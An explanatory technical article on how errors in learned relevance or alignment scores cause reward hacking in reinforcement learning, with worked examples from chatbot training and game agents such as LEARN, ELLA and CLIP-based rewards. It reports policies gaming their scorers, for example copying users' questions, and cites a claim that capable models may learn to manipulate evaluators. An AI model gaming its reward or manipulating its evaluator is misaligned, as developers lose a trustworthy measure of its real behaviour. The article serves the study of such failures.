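# How reward models that misjudge relevance or alignment teach a policy unwanted behaviour

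## How a relevance or alignment score becomes a learned behaviour

A reward model is a program that scores the outputs of another AI system. Developers use the scores to train that system to produce more of whatever scores well. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Preference-free Alignment Learning with Regularized Relevance Reward*, trained a chatbot this way, scoring each answer only on its relevance to the user's question. About 40% of the trained chatbot's answers were copies of the question.

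The scoring model and the training algorithm both worked as intended in that run. The score came from a search model that measures how similar two texts are, so repeating the question scored well, and the training algorithm raised the score. To explain why the policy learned to copy, we need some basics of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial, error and reward.

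### From a score to an update

The system being trained is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, uses a thermostat as an example. The situation is the room temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat turns the heater on and off at random. Over many trials, the choices that bring reward become more probable, and the thermostat learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold.

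Unlike the thermostat's reward, helpfulness can't be written down as a rule, so chatbot developers use a reward model instead. This is often a neural network trained on pairs of answers that people ranked, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. It can also be a language-model judge, which grades outputs according to written instructions. The instructions may include a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and a program sums the marks into a reward. Chatbot training usually has only one step per episode: the prompt is the situation, the whole answer is the action, and the answer gets one score at the end.

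Most of this training uses a policy gradient. The algorithm samples outputs from the policy, collects their scores and shifts the policy's internal parameters θ by a small amount:

Δθ ∝ A(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to output y for prompt x, and the gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable. The advantage A(y) sets how far to move, and its sign sets whether to move towards y or away from it. In its simplest form

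A(y) = r(y) − V

where r(y) is the reward for the output and V is the average reward that the policy currently earns on that prompt. Because of the subtraction, only differences between outputs count. A reward model that marks every answer 0.2 too low does no damage at all, since the 0.2 drops out.

Algorithms differ in how they estimate V. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Kim and Seo used, trains an extra network to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does without the extra network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

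A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose a user asks how to keep bread from going stale, and the policy gives three real answers and one copy of the question. A relevance scorer gives the real answers 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and gives the copy 0.9. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.19, so the copy gets an advantage of +1.6, while the real answers get −1.1, −0.5 and 0. The update therefore raises the probability of copying the question and lowers the probability of two good answers, because they scored below a mean that the copy had raised.

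Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores can turn small scoring errors into large updates. If three answers score 0.50 and a fourth scores 0.51, the fourth gets an advantage of about 1.7, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. A scorer that slightly favours an irrelevant feature can therefore produce updates as large as those from a big difference in score, whenever the answers would otherwise score the same. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division because of the weight it gives to prompts with little variation in reward.

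Developers commonly add a brake. They keep a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training, the reference policy, and subtract a penalty that grows as the new policy drifts away from it:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In this direction, it is largest where the new policy puts a lot of probability on outputs that the reference policy gave very little. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. By a standard result, the best policy under this objective multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales so the total is 1. With β = 0.1, an undeserved reward of 0.3 multiplies an output's odds by e³, or about 20. A copy that used to appear once in a thousand answers would then appear about once in fifty. The penalty restrains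 deserved and undeserved gains alike, so it limits the effect of a reward error without removing it. Lambert also notes that many recent training runs for mathematical and logical reasoning omit the penalty.

### Relevance and alignment

A relevance score measures whether an action, subtask or answer bears on the task at all. An alignment score measures how well behaviour matches an instruction, image prompt, reference answer, personality or norm that somebody has specified. This is a much narrower sense of "alignment" than in "AI alignment", the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. Kim and Seo combine relevance and alignment in their definition of relevance, under which an answer should be "appropriate and directly connected to the specific needs or requests" of the user, but it is more useful to separate them.

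An output can be relevant without being aligned, or aligned without being relevant. If a user asks for an egg-free bread recipe in under a hundred words and gets a long essay on brioche, the answer is relevant to baking bread but matches nothing in the request. The opposite can happen when a video game walkthrough tells the player to climb down a ladder and fetch a key. An agent that already has the key and climbs down the ladder again matches the instruction, but the climb is no longer relevant to finishing the level.

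A reward for one of these properties therefore leaves the other unprotected. The copied question stays on topic and answers nothing.

### When the score is wrong

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the proxy reward, which is the score used in training, from the ground truth reward, or true reward, which would capture the intended goal exactly. Training uses a proxy because nobody has access to the true reward in practice. A reward error is any case where the two differ.

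A false positive is a high reward for behaviour that does not deserve it, like the 0.9 for the copied question. A false negative is a low reward for behaviour that deserves a high one, as when an automatic mathematics checker fails to parse a correct answer. Sometimes false negatives only slow learning down, but they can also reinforce a worse answer, because an answer's advantage is measured relative to the others in its group. If the checker rejects the best answer, the second-best can move above the group's average and gain the probability that the best answer loses.

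The effect of a scoring error on the policy depends on what the error correlates with. If a judge adds or subtracts a few tenths at random, the errors roughly cancel over thousands of samples, and the policy still moves in the right direction, though more slowly. An error is systematic when it correlates with a feature that the policy can reproduce, such as the question's own wording or a confident tone. Every output with that feature is then misjudged in the same direction. Because a neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, rewarding it for copying one question also makes it somewhat more likely to copy others.

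The distinction between random and systematic errors is not sharp. Many reward models give the same output the same score every time, so even an arbitrary mistake repeats whenever the output does. A policy trained repeatedly on the same prompt could learn that mistake. Such a mistake is less dangerous because it shares no feature with other mistakes, so the policy has no pattern to apply to other outputs.

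Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy reward while the true reward stagnates or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, cites a stricter formal definition that requires the true reward to fall. The survey connects reward hacking with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. On its account, a high proxy score goes with real quality early in training, but continued optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score diverges from quality.

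Reward hacking differs from overfitting, in which a system memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert points out that a policy that hacks its reward has improved at the proxy, on new prompts as well as old. The problem is that the proxy doesn't accurately measure the intended behaviour.

Reward hacking doesn't require intent, although the word "hacking" suggests it. The chatbot that copied questions didn't need any representation of its scorer to learn to do so, because the update rule was enough to reinforce responses that scored well. Wang and colleagues do argue, however, that capable models can come to treat the evaluator as something to manipulate.

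### Reward shaping and the loop that pays

A chatbot gets a score for every answer, but a game agent may need thousands of steps before it receives any reward, and it can't learn by trial and error if no trial ever succeeds. Designers usually address this with reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards along the way to guide learning. A policy trained with these rewards is called a shaped policy. It can learn to pursue the extra rewards at the expense of the original goal. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a learner that has to ride a bicycle to a distant goal and gets a bonus for staying balanced. It may end up riding in circles, because turning towards the goal risks a fall. Similarly, a robot footballer with a bonus for getting the ball can collect more reward from touching it than from scoring.

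In a small example, three states, A, B and C, form a ring, with an exit from C. Exiting gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode, and no other step gives a reward. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ = 0.9. From A, going directly through B and C to the exit is worth 0.9² × 5 = 4.05, and going round the ring forever is worth 0.

A designer who wants to draw the agent towards C adds a bonus of 1 for each of the steps A→B and B→C. This is the arbitrary bonus in the table, and the last column shows an alternative that the next paragraphs explain.

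| Step | Original reward | Arbitrary bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 0 | +1 | +0.9 |
| B→C | 0 | +1 | +0.8 |
| C→A | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| C→exit | 5 | 0 | −2 |

With the arbitrary bonus, the direct route is worth 1 + 0.9 + 4.05 = 5.95. One lap of the ring is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and each further lap is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 of the one before, so endless laps are worth 1.9 / (1 − 0.729), or about 7.01. Circling has become the best policy because the bonus rewarded real progress but never penalised going back.

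Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which typically expresses how near the state is to the goal. Then, for a step from s to s′, pay

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, setting Φ to 0 at A, 1 at B, 2 at C and 0 at the exit gives the last column of the table. A lap from A now earns 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.81 × 2 = 0, so circling is again worth nothing. The direct route is again worth exactly 4.05.

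The cancellation is general. The potential added when the agent enters a state is subtracted when it leaves, after discounting. Over a whole episode the intermediate potentials cancel and the bonuses sum to −Φ(starting state), provided the potential is zero at the end. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps in a loop can still bring a positive bonus, and that the bonuses over a lap need not sum to zero. From B, for instance, one lap totals −0.271 and endless laps total −1, the same as the direct route from B to the exit. Every route from a given state receives the same total, so the bonus cannot change which route is best.

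Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward for moving between states can make a worse policy optimal in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task's structure.

Potential-based shaping is attractive for learned scores because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged for any Φ, even if the model that supplies Φ misjudges a state. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses this guarantee and derives its potentials from a model that processes images and text. A poor potential can still misdirect exploration, though, because the guarantee covers only the optimal policy. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the speed of learning depends on how the designer defines the potential.

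Most learned scores that serve as rewards lack the potential-based form. In games, designers often add the score itself as a bonus for each step that looks relevant, without subtracting anything later. The potential-based form would be useless for a chatbot because each episode has only one step, from the prompt to an end state where the potential is zero. The formula then gives F = −Φ(prompt) for every possible answer, so the policy can't learn from it which answer to prefer. A chatbot's learned score is the whole reward, so there is no other reward for a guarantee to protect.

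### The chain from error to behaviour

A misjudgement by the reward model reaches the policy by a fixed route:

scoring error → an output the policy can produce → positive advantage → higher probability → more such outputs

The last link feeds back into the earlier ones. In a simplified setting with a single prompt, Shang and colleagues show that the pressure on an output is its probability times its advantage, π(y) · A(y). Suppose copies score 0.9 and all real answers score 0.5. When 1% of answers are copies, the average reward is 0.504, a copy has an advantage of 0.396, and the pressure is about 0.004. When 40% are copies, the average is 0.66 and the advantage is only 0.24, but the pressure is 0.096, about 24 times as strong. Real answers then score 0.16 below the average and lose probability with each update. The process slows only when copies are so common that the average reward is close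 to 0.9.

When the reward model wrongly scores a good output below the average (a false negative), the policy learns to produce that output less often. The algorithm then has fewer samples from which to correct the mistake.

A scoring error does not always become a learned behaviour. An undeserved reward has almost no effect if the policy almost never produces the output, because the reward is multiplied by a probability close to zero. Low probability was not an obstacle to copying the question, since repeating a prompt is among the easiest things a language model can do. Shang and colleagues prove that certain other errors are harmless or even speed up learning.

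## Game agents rewarded for subtasks judged relevant

Two early systems, LEARN and ELLA, gave game agents a bonus for behaviour that a neural network classified as relevant to a written instruction. Both papers argue that a wrong classification could not change which policy was best. The game task's own reward can in principle correct a mistaken bonus, but an agent may have to learn from bonuses alone for a long time before it first receives that reward.

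### LEARN: relevance from action counts

In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) defined 15 tasks in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders, jumps over skulls and collects keys. Each task was a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal, and came with written descriptions of the route, such as "climb down the ladder". The agent got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise.

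LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network) takes a description and a list of 18 numbers, one for each action in the game. Each number is the fraction of steps so far on which the agent chose that action. If the agent moved left on 60 of 100 steps and jumped on the other 40, the list contains 0.6 for left, 0.4 for jump and zeros elsewhere. The network outputs the probability p_R that the actions and the description are related, and the probability p_U that they are not.

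To train the network, Goyal and colleagues cut recordings of human play into 2,708 three-second clips and paid crowd workers to write an instruction for each. Filtering left 6,870 descriptions. A "related" example paired a stretch of play with its own description. For an "unrelated" example, they replaced the description with one from elsewhere or replaced the action frequencies with random ones.

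They turned the network's output into a reward with the potential-based formula. The potential is φ = p_R − p_U, which runs from −1 to 1, and the bonus at step t is

R_lang = γφ(f_t) − φ(f_{t−1})

where f_t is the list of action frequencies at that step. If p_R rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the potential rises from 0 to 0.4 and the agent earns about 0.4. If p_R then falls back to 0.5, the agent loses about as much.

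After 500,000 steps of training with PPO, agents with the language reward had completed their task an average of 1,529 times, compared with 903 for agents without it. The paper reports this as a 60% improvement, though the averages differ by 69%. The language reward significantly sped up learning on 11 of the 15 tasks, made no significant difference on three and slowed learning on one. However, plain PPO is a weak baseline for this game. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn later found in *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (2023) that a language reward could slow an agent that already explored well.

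### The "jump" failure

To find out what the network was rewarding, Goyal and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the frequency of each action and the network's prediction. For "climb down the ladder", "down" was the only common action with a positive correlation, at 0.07. The others fell between −0.55 and −0.61, so the reward helped mainly by discouraging irrelevant actions.

Task 14 was the one on which the language reward slowed learning. Its three descriptions gave these correlations:

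| Description | Jump | Left | Right | Down | Jump-left | Jump-right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jump once then down" | 0.07 | 0.51 | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| "go down the rope and to the bottom" | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| "jump once and climb down the stick" | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The first description does not mention moving left, but left was as strongly associated with a high score as down was. A plain jump had almost no association. Goyal and colleagues found that descriptions containing "jump" generally gave poor results. They suggest this is because players usually jump while moving sideways, and because people write "jump" for three different actions: jump, jump-left and jump-right.

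That explanation doesn't account for everything in the table. The second description doesn't contain the word "jump", yet its correlations with left and right are both higher than its correlation with down. The significance test also pools the runs from all three descriptions, so it can't show that "jump" caused the slowdown.

Random errors did much less damage. When Goyal and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 1.0 to the potential on another task, the language reward still sped up learning. This fits the distinction between random and systematic errors, since a network that associates "jump once then down" with moving left makes the same mistake in every episode. The two results come from different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

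Goyal and colleagues proved that their language reward does not change which policies are optimal, by treating the action counts as part of the game's state and applying Ng and colleagues' theorem. The best route in Task 14 was therefore the same with or without the language reward, but the agent learned it more slowly with the reward.

The proof also requires the potential to be zero at the end of the episode. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues explain in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) that otherwise an episode of N steps leaves a term γ^N Φ(final state), which the agent's actions can influence. They count LEARN among the methods that preserve the best policy, but LEARN's published formula does not treat the last step differently.

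### ELLA: two classifiers and a bonus

LEARN's action frequencies omit the order of the actions and the objects around the agent. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) rewards completed subtasks instead. It uses BabyAI, a grid world with coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors, where the layout changes every episode. A typical task is "put the ball next to the box", and BabyAI itself gives no reward until the agent has finished the task.

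ELLA also has a list of simpler instructions, such as "go to the ball", and gives the agent a bonus λ for completing one that is relevant to the task. These instructions need not cover every step of the task. For example, "go to the ball" helps with putting the ball next to the box, but the agent must still discover how to pick the ball up and put it down.

Two classifiers control the bonus. The termination classifier predicts from the agent's current view whether it has completed a given subtask. Mirchandani and colleagues trained it in advance on 15,000 episodes from a programmed expert. They used the final view of each episode as an example of a completed subtask, and a randomly chosen view from the same episode as an example of an unfinished one. They added more negative examples by pairing final views with the wrong instructions. The classifier reached 99% accuracy on a balanced validation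 set.

The relevance classifier takes only the text of the task and the text of a subtask, and predicts whether the subtask helps. It has no access to the grid, so it gives the same answer in every layout. It learns online, from the agent's own successes, and Mirchandani and colleagues initialise it to label every subtask relevant. Training then repeats the following steps:

1. The agent attempts a batch of tasks with its current policy.
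2. The termination classifier checks each step for completed subtasks.
3. The program adds λ at the step where the agent first completes a subtask that the relevance classifier labels relevant. Each subtask pays at most once per episode, and each step pays at most one λ.
4. If the attempt succeeded, the program deducts the bonuses from the final reward and stores the list of completed subtasks. If it already has a list for the same task, it keeps only the subtasks that appear on both. If the lists have nothing in common, it keeps the new one.
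5. PPO updates the policy. At regular intervals, the relevance classifier trains on the stored lists, with the listed subtasks as relevant examples and the rest as irrelevant ones.

Comparing lists removes subtasks that the agent completed by coincidence. An agent that puts the ball next to the box may have visited a red door on the way, which puts "go to the red door" on the list. The next success without a visit to the door removes it. This works only if the agent succeeds at the same task repeatedly. The comparison also removes a useful subtask such as "go to the ball" if the termination classifier misses it in one success, and the subtask can return only if a later comparison finds nothing in common.

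An agent's success at a task is weak evidence that each step was useful. *HIPIF* (2026), which trains language-model agents to set their own subgoals, addresses a similar problem, in which a faulty subgoal can be "masked by eventual task success". It penalises subgoals that end in a message such as "Nothing happens", even when the agent later completes the task.

### Results and classifier errors

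Mirchandani and colleagues compared ELLA with LEARN and plain PPO on six families of tasks, with three runs each. ELLA learned faster on four of them. In one of these, the agent had to find a key of the right colour before opening a locked door. Random exploration rarely achieves this, but ELLA's bonus for picking up keys led the agent to do it. ELLA made no difference on a family whose subtasks were about as hard as the tasks themselves. It helped only slightly on a family with more than 1.5 million possible instructions, where instructions seldom repeated and the lists of relevant subtasks stayed noisy.

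LEARN performed poorly in BabyAI. Mirchandani and colleagues suggest that action frequencies carry less information about an instruction when the layout keeps changing. They also trained LEARN's network on simple instructions but used it to score behaviour on more complex ones.

They tested the effect of errors in each classifier separately. Cutting the termination classifier's training data from 15,000 pairs to 2,000 did not hurt performance, but cutting it to 500 did. With 100 pairs, the classifier's accuracy fell to 66%, and the rewards were too noisy for the agent to learn properly. They also replaced the learned relevance classifier with perfect labels after an initial period in which completing any subtask earned a reward. Perfect labels helped slightly on three of four tasks and made little difference on the fourth.

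Relevance errors therefore did little harm in these tasks. One likely reason is that an irrelevant subtask still gives the agent practice at moving around and handling objects, whereas a bad termination classifier can reward the agent when it has completed no subtask. However, the relevance test was less severe, because Mirchandani and colleagues compared perfect relevance labels only with ELLA's normal ones and did not try a relevance classifier as inaccurate as their worst termination classifier.

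### The offset

If the agent kept all its bonuses, it could earn more by completing extra subtasks before finishing the task. ELLA prevents this by deducting the bonuses when the agent succeeds. For a success at step N, it subtracts

Σ λγ^(t−N)

from the final reward, where the sum covers every step t at which the agent earned a bonus. The exponent is negative, so each deduction is larger than the original bonus, by exactly enough to make up for discounting. The total return is then the same as if there had been no bonuses.

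Failed episodes keep their bonuses. Deducting them there too would also protect the best policy, but it would take away the agent's incentive to try subtasks before it can complete the task. ELLA instead limits the size of the bonus:

λ < γ^H · r_H / n

Here H is the maximum number of steps in an episode, r_H is the reward for succeeding on the last step, and n is the number of subtasks. Under this limit, an agent that completes every subtask and then fails earns less than one that succeeds on the last step.

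The limit on λ is very strict. In the one-room version of the "put next" task, H is 128, n is 36 and γ is 0.99. The reward for success at step N is 20 × (1 − 0.9N/128), which is 2 at the last step, so λ must stay below about 0.015. Mirchandani and colleagues found that such a small bonus had little effect on learning. They relaxed the limit by assuming that the best policy needs at most 40 steps, which allowed a λ of 0.25. They also chose values of 3, 5 and 10 to break the limit, and these distracted the agent from the task and made learning unstable.

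### An irrelevant red door

Suppose the task is "put the ball next to the box", and the relevance classifier labels "go to the ball" relevant, which is correct, and "go to the red door" relevant, which is wrong. The episode limit, discount factor and task reward are the same as above. The value of λ is 3, far above its proper limit, to make the effect of the error visible. All amounts in the table are discounted to the start of the episode.

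| Route | Task reward | Bonuses | Total without offset | Total with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball at step 8, finish at step 20 | 14.06 | 2.77 | 16.83 | 14.06 |
| Red door at step 4, ball at step 14, finish at step 27 | 12.35 | 5.49 | 17.84 | 12.35 |
| Red door at step 4, never finish | 0 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| Wander, never finish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The offset makes the direct route better than the detour to the red door, which would otherwise be the best route. On the detour, the agent collects two bonuses of 3 and then loses 7.20 of its final reward of 16.20.

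With λ at 0.25, the detour would score lower even without the offset (12.81 against 14.29), because its seven extra steps reduce the score by more than the door bonus adds. The small bonus therefore gives a good deal of protection by itself.

The offset has no effect in the last two rows. An agent that has not yet learned to finish the task earns 2.88 for going to the door and 0 for wandering, so visits to the door have a positive advantage and become more likely. Once the agent can finish the task, the larger reward for finishing can outweigh the reward that formed this habit.

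### What the offset leaves exposed

The agent may never succeed, because spending time at the red door leaves it less time to find out how to carry the ball. The relevance classifier can correct its label only from successful episodes, so without any it continues to label every subtask relevant.

The relaxed limit on λ also risks rewarding an agent more for collecting bonuses than for finishing the task. With λ at 0.25, an agent that succeeds at step 120 earns 0.94, while one that collects bonuses at steps 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 and never finishes earns 1.08. The best policy would still finish quickly and earn far more, but an agent early in training that has only just managed a slow success could earn more by giving up and visiting objects. The argument for the offset also assumes that the task reward comes only on completion and that the agent can still complete the task in the time remaining.

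A deduction at the end of an episode can also interfere with learning. Forbes and colleagues tested this kind of correction in a grid world with a key and a locked door, deducting the exploration bonuses at the end of every episode, whether the agent succeeded or failed. In two of three settings, the agent did no better than one without a bonus. They suggest that the large final penalty can teach an agent to avoid the places where episodes end, which in an exploration task may be the places it needs to reach. Subtracting the average bonus at each step kept the final penalty small and solved the problem.

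The deduction grows much larger in longer games. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.25 at the start of an episode requires a deduction of about 0.9 after 128 steps, but about 5,800 after 1,000 steps. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, applied the end-of-episode deduction to an exploration bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, and the agent never scored a point. Their alternative adjusts a bonus only when it would make a worse action look better or a better action look worse, according to current estimates. One version of this method outperformed the unmodified exploration bonus.

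### Subtasks from language models

More recent systems get subtasks from a language model in advance, so they do not need a first success to identify the relevant ones, but the language model can still be wrong. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) used an open model with 14 billion parameters to plan 20 grid-world tasks. Its plans had eight subgoals on average, of which 5.3 matched nothing in the researchers' own plans, and they covered only 54.8% of the researchers' subgoals. The researchers matched subgoals by shared words, so some of the mismatches may be correct subgoals worded differently.

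Hounwanou and colleagues propose using a language model's progress scores as potentials. *STO-RL* (2026) bases its potential on a language model's ordering of the subgoals, which restores the order information that LEARN discarded. Both methods offer the same kind of protection as LEARN, and that protection did not prevent the slowdown on task 14.

Agents can still learn well from imperfect subgoals. In a text-based crafting game, *SCOPE* (2025) found that carefully hand-made subgoals raised the success rate by only 2% over a language model's subgoals, which were hard to interpret and possibly suboptimal. In *Words as Beacons* (2024), Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and colleagues gave agents a bonus for each subgoal they reached, without any offset. They measured how often three language models chose the wrong object or position, and reproduced those errors during training. Their agents still learned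 30 to 200 times faster than agents trained with earlier methods. However, a statistical model generated the errors at random, so the agents did not face one fixed mistake like LEARN's association of "jump" with moving left.

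## Game agents rewarded when video resembles an instruction

LEARN scored an agent's action counts and had no access to the screen. Later systems compare footage of the game directly with the instruction, using a vision-language model, a neural network trained on pictures or video together with text. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested two such systems in three games. Agents trained with the language reward scored lower than agents trained on the game's reward alone. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward model rewarded agents for falling off cliffs.

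### From footage to reward

CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers. Training moves the vectors for a picture and its own caption closer together and moves the vectors for mismatched pairs apart. The vector for a picture of a ladder therefore ends up near the vector for the word "ladder".

To score an agent, the reward model encodes the recent footage τ and the instruction l, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

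r(τ, l) = E(τ) · E(l) / (‖E(τ)‖ ‖E(l)‖)

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. A program scales this value and adds it to the game's own reward.

Since a walkthrough contains many instructions, the program keeps a pointer to the current one. In the systems that Huang and colleagues tested, the pointer moves to the next instruction when the agent has collected a total reward of 2.0 for the current one. Nothing else checks whether the agent has followed the instruction. If irrelevant footage earns 0.25 at every step, the pointer moves on after eight steps.

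Of the two systems, Pixl2R scores only the latest frame, while ELLM- scores changes across a short stretch of play. Huang and colleagues adapted ELLM- from an earlier system, ELLM, whose published results depended on a simplified game and a hard-coded reward model. Because the games look nothing like the photographs CLIP learned from, the researchers trained the vision-language models further on expert play, with about 80,000 pairs of footage and instruction for two of the games and about 300 handmade pairs for Montezuma's Revenge.

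### What similarity leaves out

Huang and colleagues attribute many of the false positives to two faults in cosine similarity, one of which they call state entanglement. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share almost all their words, so their vectors are close together even though the actions lead to different states. An agent that takes the wrong pill can therefore earn nearly the full reward.

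The other fault is composition insensitivity. An instruction such as "tidy the room before leaving" contains two tasks in a fixed order, but a single similarity score can be high even when the agent has done only one task, or both in the wrong order. The pointer doesn't help because it enforces the order of sentences, not the order of steps within a sentence.

To test for these faults, Huang and colleagues altered matching pairs of footage and instruction in four ways:

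- They played the footage backwards.
- They negated the instruction, for example by changing "do" to "do not do".
- They joined two clips and their two instructions, then swapped the order of either the clips or the instructions.
- They joined two pairs in the same way, then cut off half of the footage or half of the text.

The altered pairs still received high similarity scores in all three games. However, shortening the instruction is a questionable test. If the footage shows an agent climbing a ladder and then taking a key, and the instruction has been cut to "climb the ladder", the agent has followed the instruction and a high score is reasonable. High scores despite reversal, negation or missing footage are clearer failures.

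The same models performed much better on ordinary test pairs. Of the pairs that the CLIP-based models accepted as matches, 98% were correct in the game Crafter and 83% to 88% in Montezuma's Revenge. These test pairs came from competent play, whereas an agent in training spends much of its time doing things no expert would do. Accuracy on expert footage is therefore weak evidence of how a model will score an agent's failures.

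### Paid for falling

Huang and colleagues then mapped where agents received their rewards during training. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent had to take a key and leave the room, agents received rewards across large parts of the room. They tended to repeat the easiest rewarded behaviour, such as moving in the direction an instruction mentioned, and neglected the jumps that needed good timing.

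A fixed map is impossible in games where the view moves, so the researchers instead counted the steps between the reward and the agent reaching the goal. They counted a reward that came too early as a false positive, and a goal reached without a response from the model as a false negative. Minigrid, a maze game drawn in simple shapes, produced many errors of both kinds, probably because its images are so unlike CLIP's training data.

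They compared the language rewards with plain PPO and with DEIR, which gives an agent a bonus for novel observations. The Minigrid task was to visit objects in a given order across nine rooms. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. The score combines the agent's success rates on all the instructions, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Agent | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
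|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

In Minigrid, Pixl2R halved plain PPO's score. Adding its reward to DEIR cut DEIR's score from 55.5 to 17.3, so a useful exploration bonus did not cancel the damage. The language reward did the least measurable harm in Montezuma's Revenge, the game with the most striking reward maps. The differences there are much smaller, and ELLM- practically ties with plain PPO.

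The Crafter result has another possible cause, which a perfect reward model would not have removed. Huang and colleagues gave the agent a fixed list of instructions that ended in mining a diamond. They report that the list held the agent back because it did not cover emergencies such as a zombie attack.

### Three simulated reward rules

In *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang and colleagues had separated the effect of false positives from other weaknesses of the neural network. They replaced the network with a program that compared the agent's states and actions with target routes through three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. The program used one of three rules:

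- Rule 1 paid 1.0 when the agent matched an instruction completely and in the right order.
- Rule 2 also paid 0.5 for a partial match, such as the right place with the wrong action, but still required the right order.
- Rule 3 paid for partial matches in any order.

The agents used PPO with random network distillation (RND), which adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The room columns give wins divided by training episodes, a measure of how fast the agent learned. The last column gives the share of training runs, over all three rooms, in which the agent ever reached the goal.

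| Language reward added to PPO and RND | Room A1 | Room A2 | Room B3 | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 | 0.633 | 0.817 | 100% |
| Rule 1 | 0.433 | 0.571 | 0.821 | 100% |
| Rule 2 | 0.225 | 0.165 | 0.161 | 73% |
| Rule 3 | 0.152 | all failed | all failed | 17% |
| Trained neural network | 0.174 | all failed | 0.033 | 17% |

Giving half the reward for partial matches was enough to slow learning severely in two rooms. Under Rule 3, agents in room A2 kept trying to carry out the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without first fetching the key that opens it. The door was near the starting point, so this reward was easy to find.

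Room A1, the easiest, was an exception because Rule 2 made no significant difference to learning speed there, although half of the runs failed. In room A2, even the perfect rewards of Rule 1 slowed the agent slightly. The agent without these rewards had found a shortcut, jumping straight to a rope, while the others followed the instructions down a ladder and along a conveyor belt.

A simplified analysis of policy-gradient learning in the same paper explains the slowdown. The pull towards successful policies is proportional to the difference between the reward for success and the reward for a partial match. If the reward is 1 for success and 0.5 for a partial match, the pull is half as strong as it would be if partial matches received no reward. Rewarding partial matches also pulls the policy towards them.

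### Extra rewards against missing rewards

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* reuses these results to argue that false positives do more harm than false negatives. The agent with no language reward learned faster than the agents under Rules 2 and 3, even though having no language reward is an extreme case of false negatives, equivalent to a reward model that misses every success.

That comparison depends on RND. PPO with neither RND nor a language reward never solved any of the three rooms. When Huang and colleagues gave it the perfect rewards of Rule 1 in room A2, it succeeded in every run. Missing every language reward therefore does no harm to an agent with another reason to explore, but an agent that depends on the language reward learns nothing. A milder test in the 2023 paper supports the claim better. Leaving intermediate steps out of the instructions, which removes some of the correct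 rewards, caused no significant slowdown.

Huang and colleagues also compared the two errors directly. They started with a perfect version of Pixl2R's reward and either deleted a percentage of the correct rewards or added a one-off reward of 0.1 in the same percentage of irrelevant states. The added rewards did more damage, even though each was a tenth the size of a correct one.

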